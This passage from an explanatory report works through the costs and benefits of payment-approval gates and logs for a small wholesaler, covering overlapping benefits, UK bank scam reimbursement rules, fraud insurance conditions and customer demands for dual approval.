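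The firm shouldn't add together separate estimates of the two controls' benefits, because they overlap. With the selective gate in place, the log is worth $1,562 a year before its costs. Without a gate, it would be worth $3,600 because the firm would have more harmful payments to investigate and recover. Adding that $3,600 to the gate's $8,340 would count about $2,040 twice.

### Refunds, insurance and customers' demands

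A gate is worth less to the firm if someone else, such as its bank, bears part of the loss. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse many victims of payment scams, but UK Finance says the rules cover individuals, micro-businesses and charities, for payments of up to £85,000. In the Home Office survey, a business with ten or more employees counts as small rather than micro. A UK firm with twelve employees may therefore not be covered, and would need to check before relying on reimbursement.

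Insurance can also reduce how much money the gate saves. In the Home Office survey, 32% of businesses had a policy that covered fraud. Among the micro and small businesses that gave a figure, the median cost was £800, though only 72 answered. If the wholesaler's policy covered everything above the first $2,500, preventing a $20,000 fraud would save the firm $2,500 instead of the full $20,000.

The opposite is true if the insurer pays only when two people have approved a change of bank details, because the gate then protects a claim worth $17,500 and the log provides evidence of both approvals. The firm should read the policy's conditions before deciding which payments to gate. Shah and colleagues found that businesses with fraud insurance were more likely than average to have each of the other nine safeguards in the survey. Insurers may have required some of these safeguards, or cautious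 owners may buy insurance and adopt other safeguards too.

A customer's demand can justify a gate even if the gate catches very little. Suppose a contract brings in $6,000 of profit a year and the customer insists that a second person approve payments. If the firm would otherwise lose the contract, it can add $6,000 to the gate's yearly benefit. Reviewing every payment using the short description would then gain the firm $3,804 a year before fixed costs, even if the reviewer never caught a harmful payment. Before agreeing to review all 4,800 payments, the wholesaler should ask whether the customer would accept approval of only the 480 riskiest.
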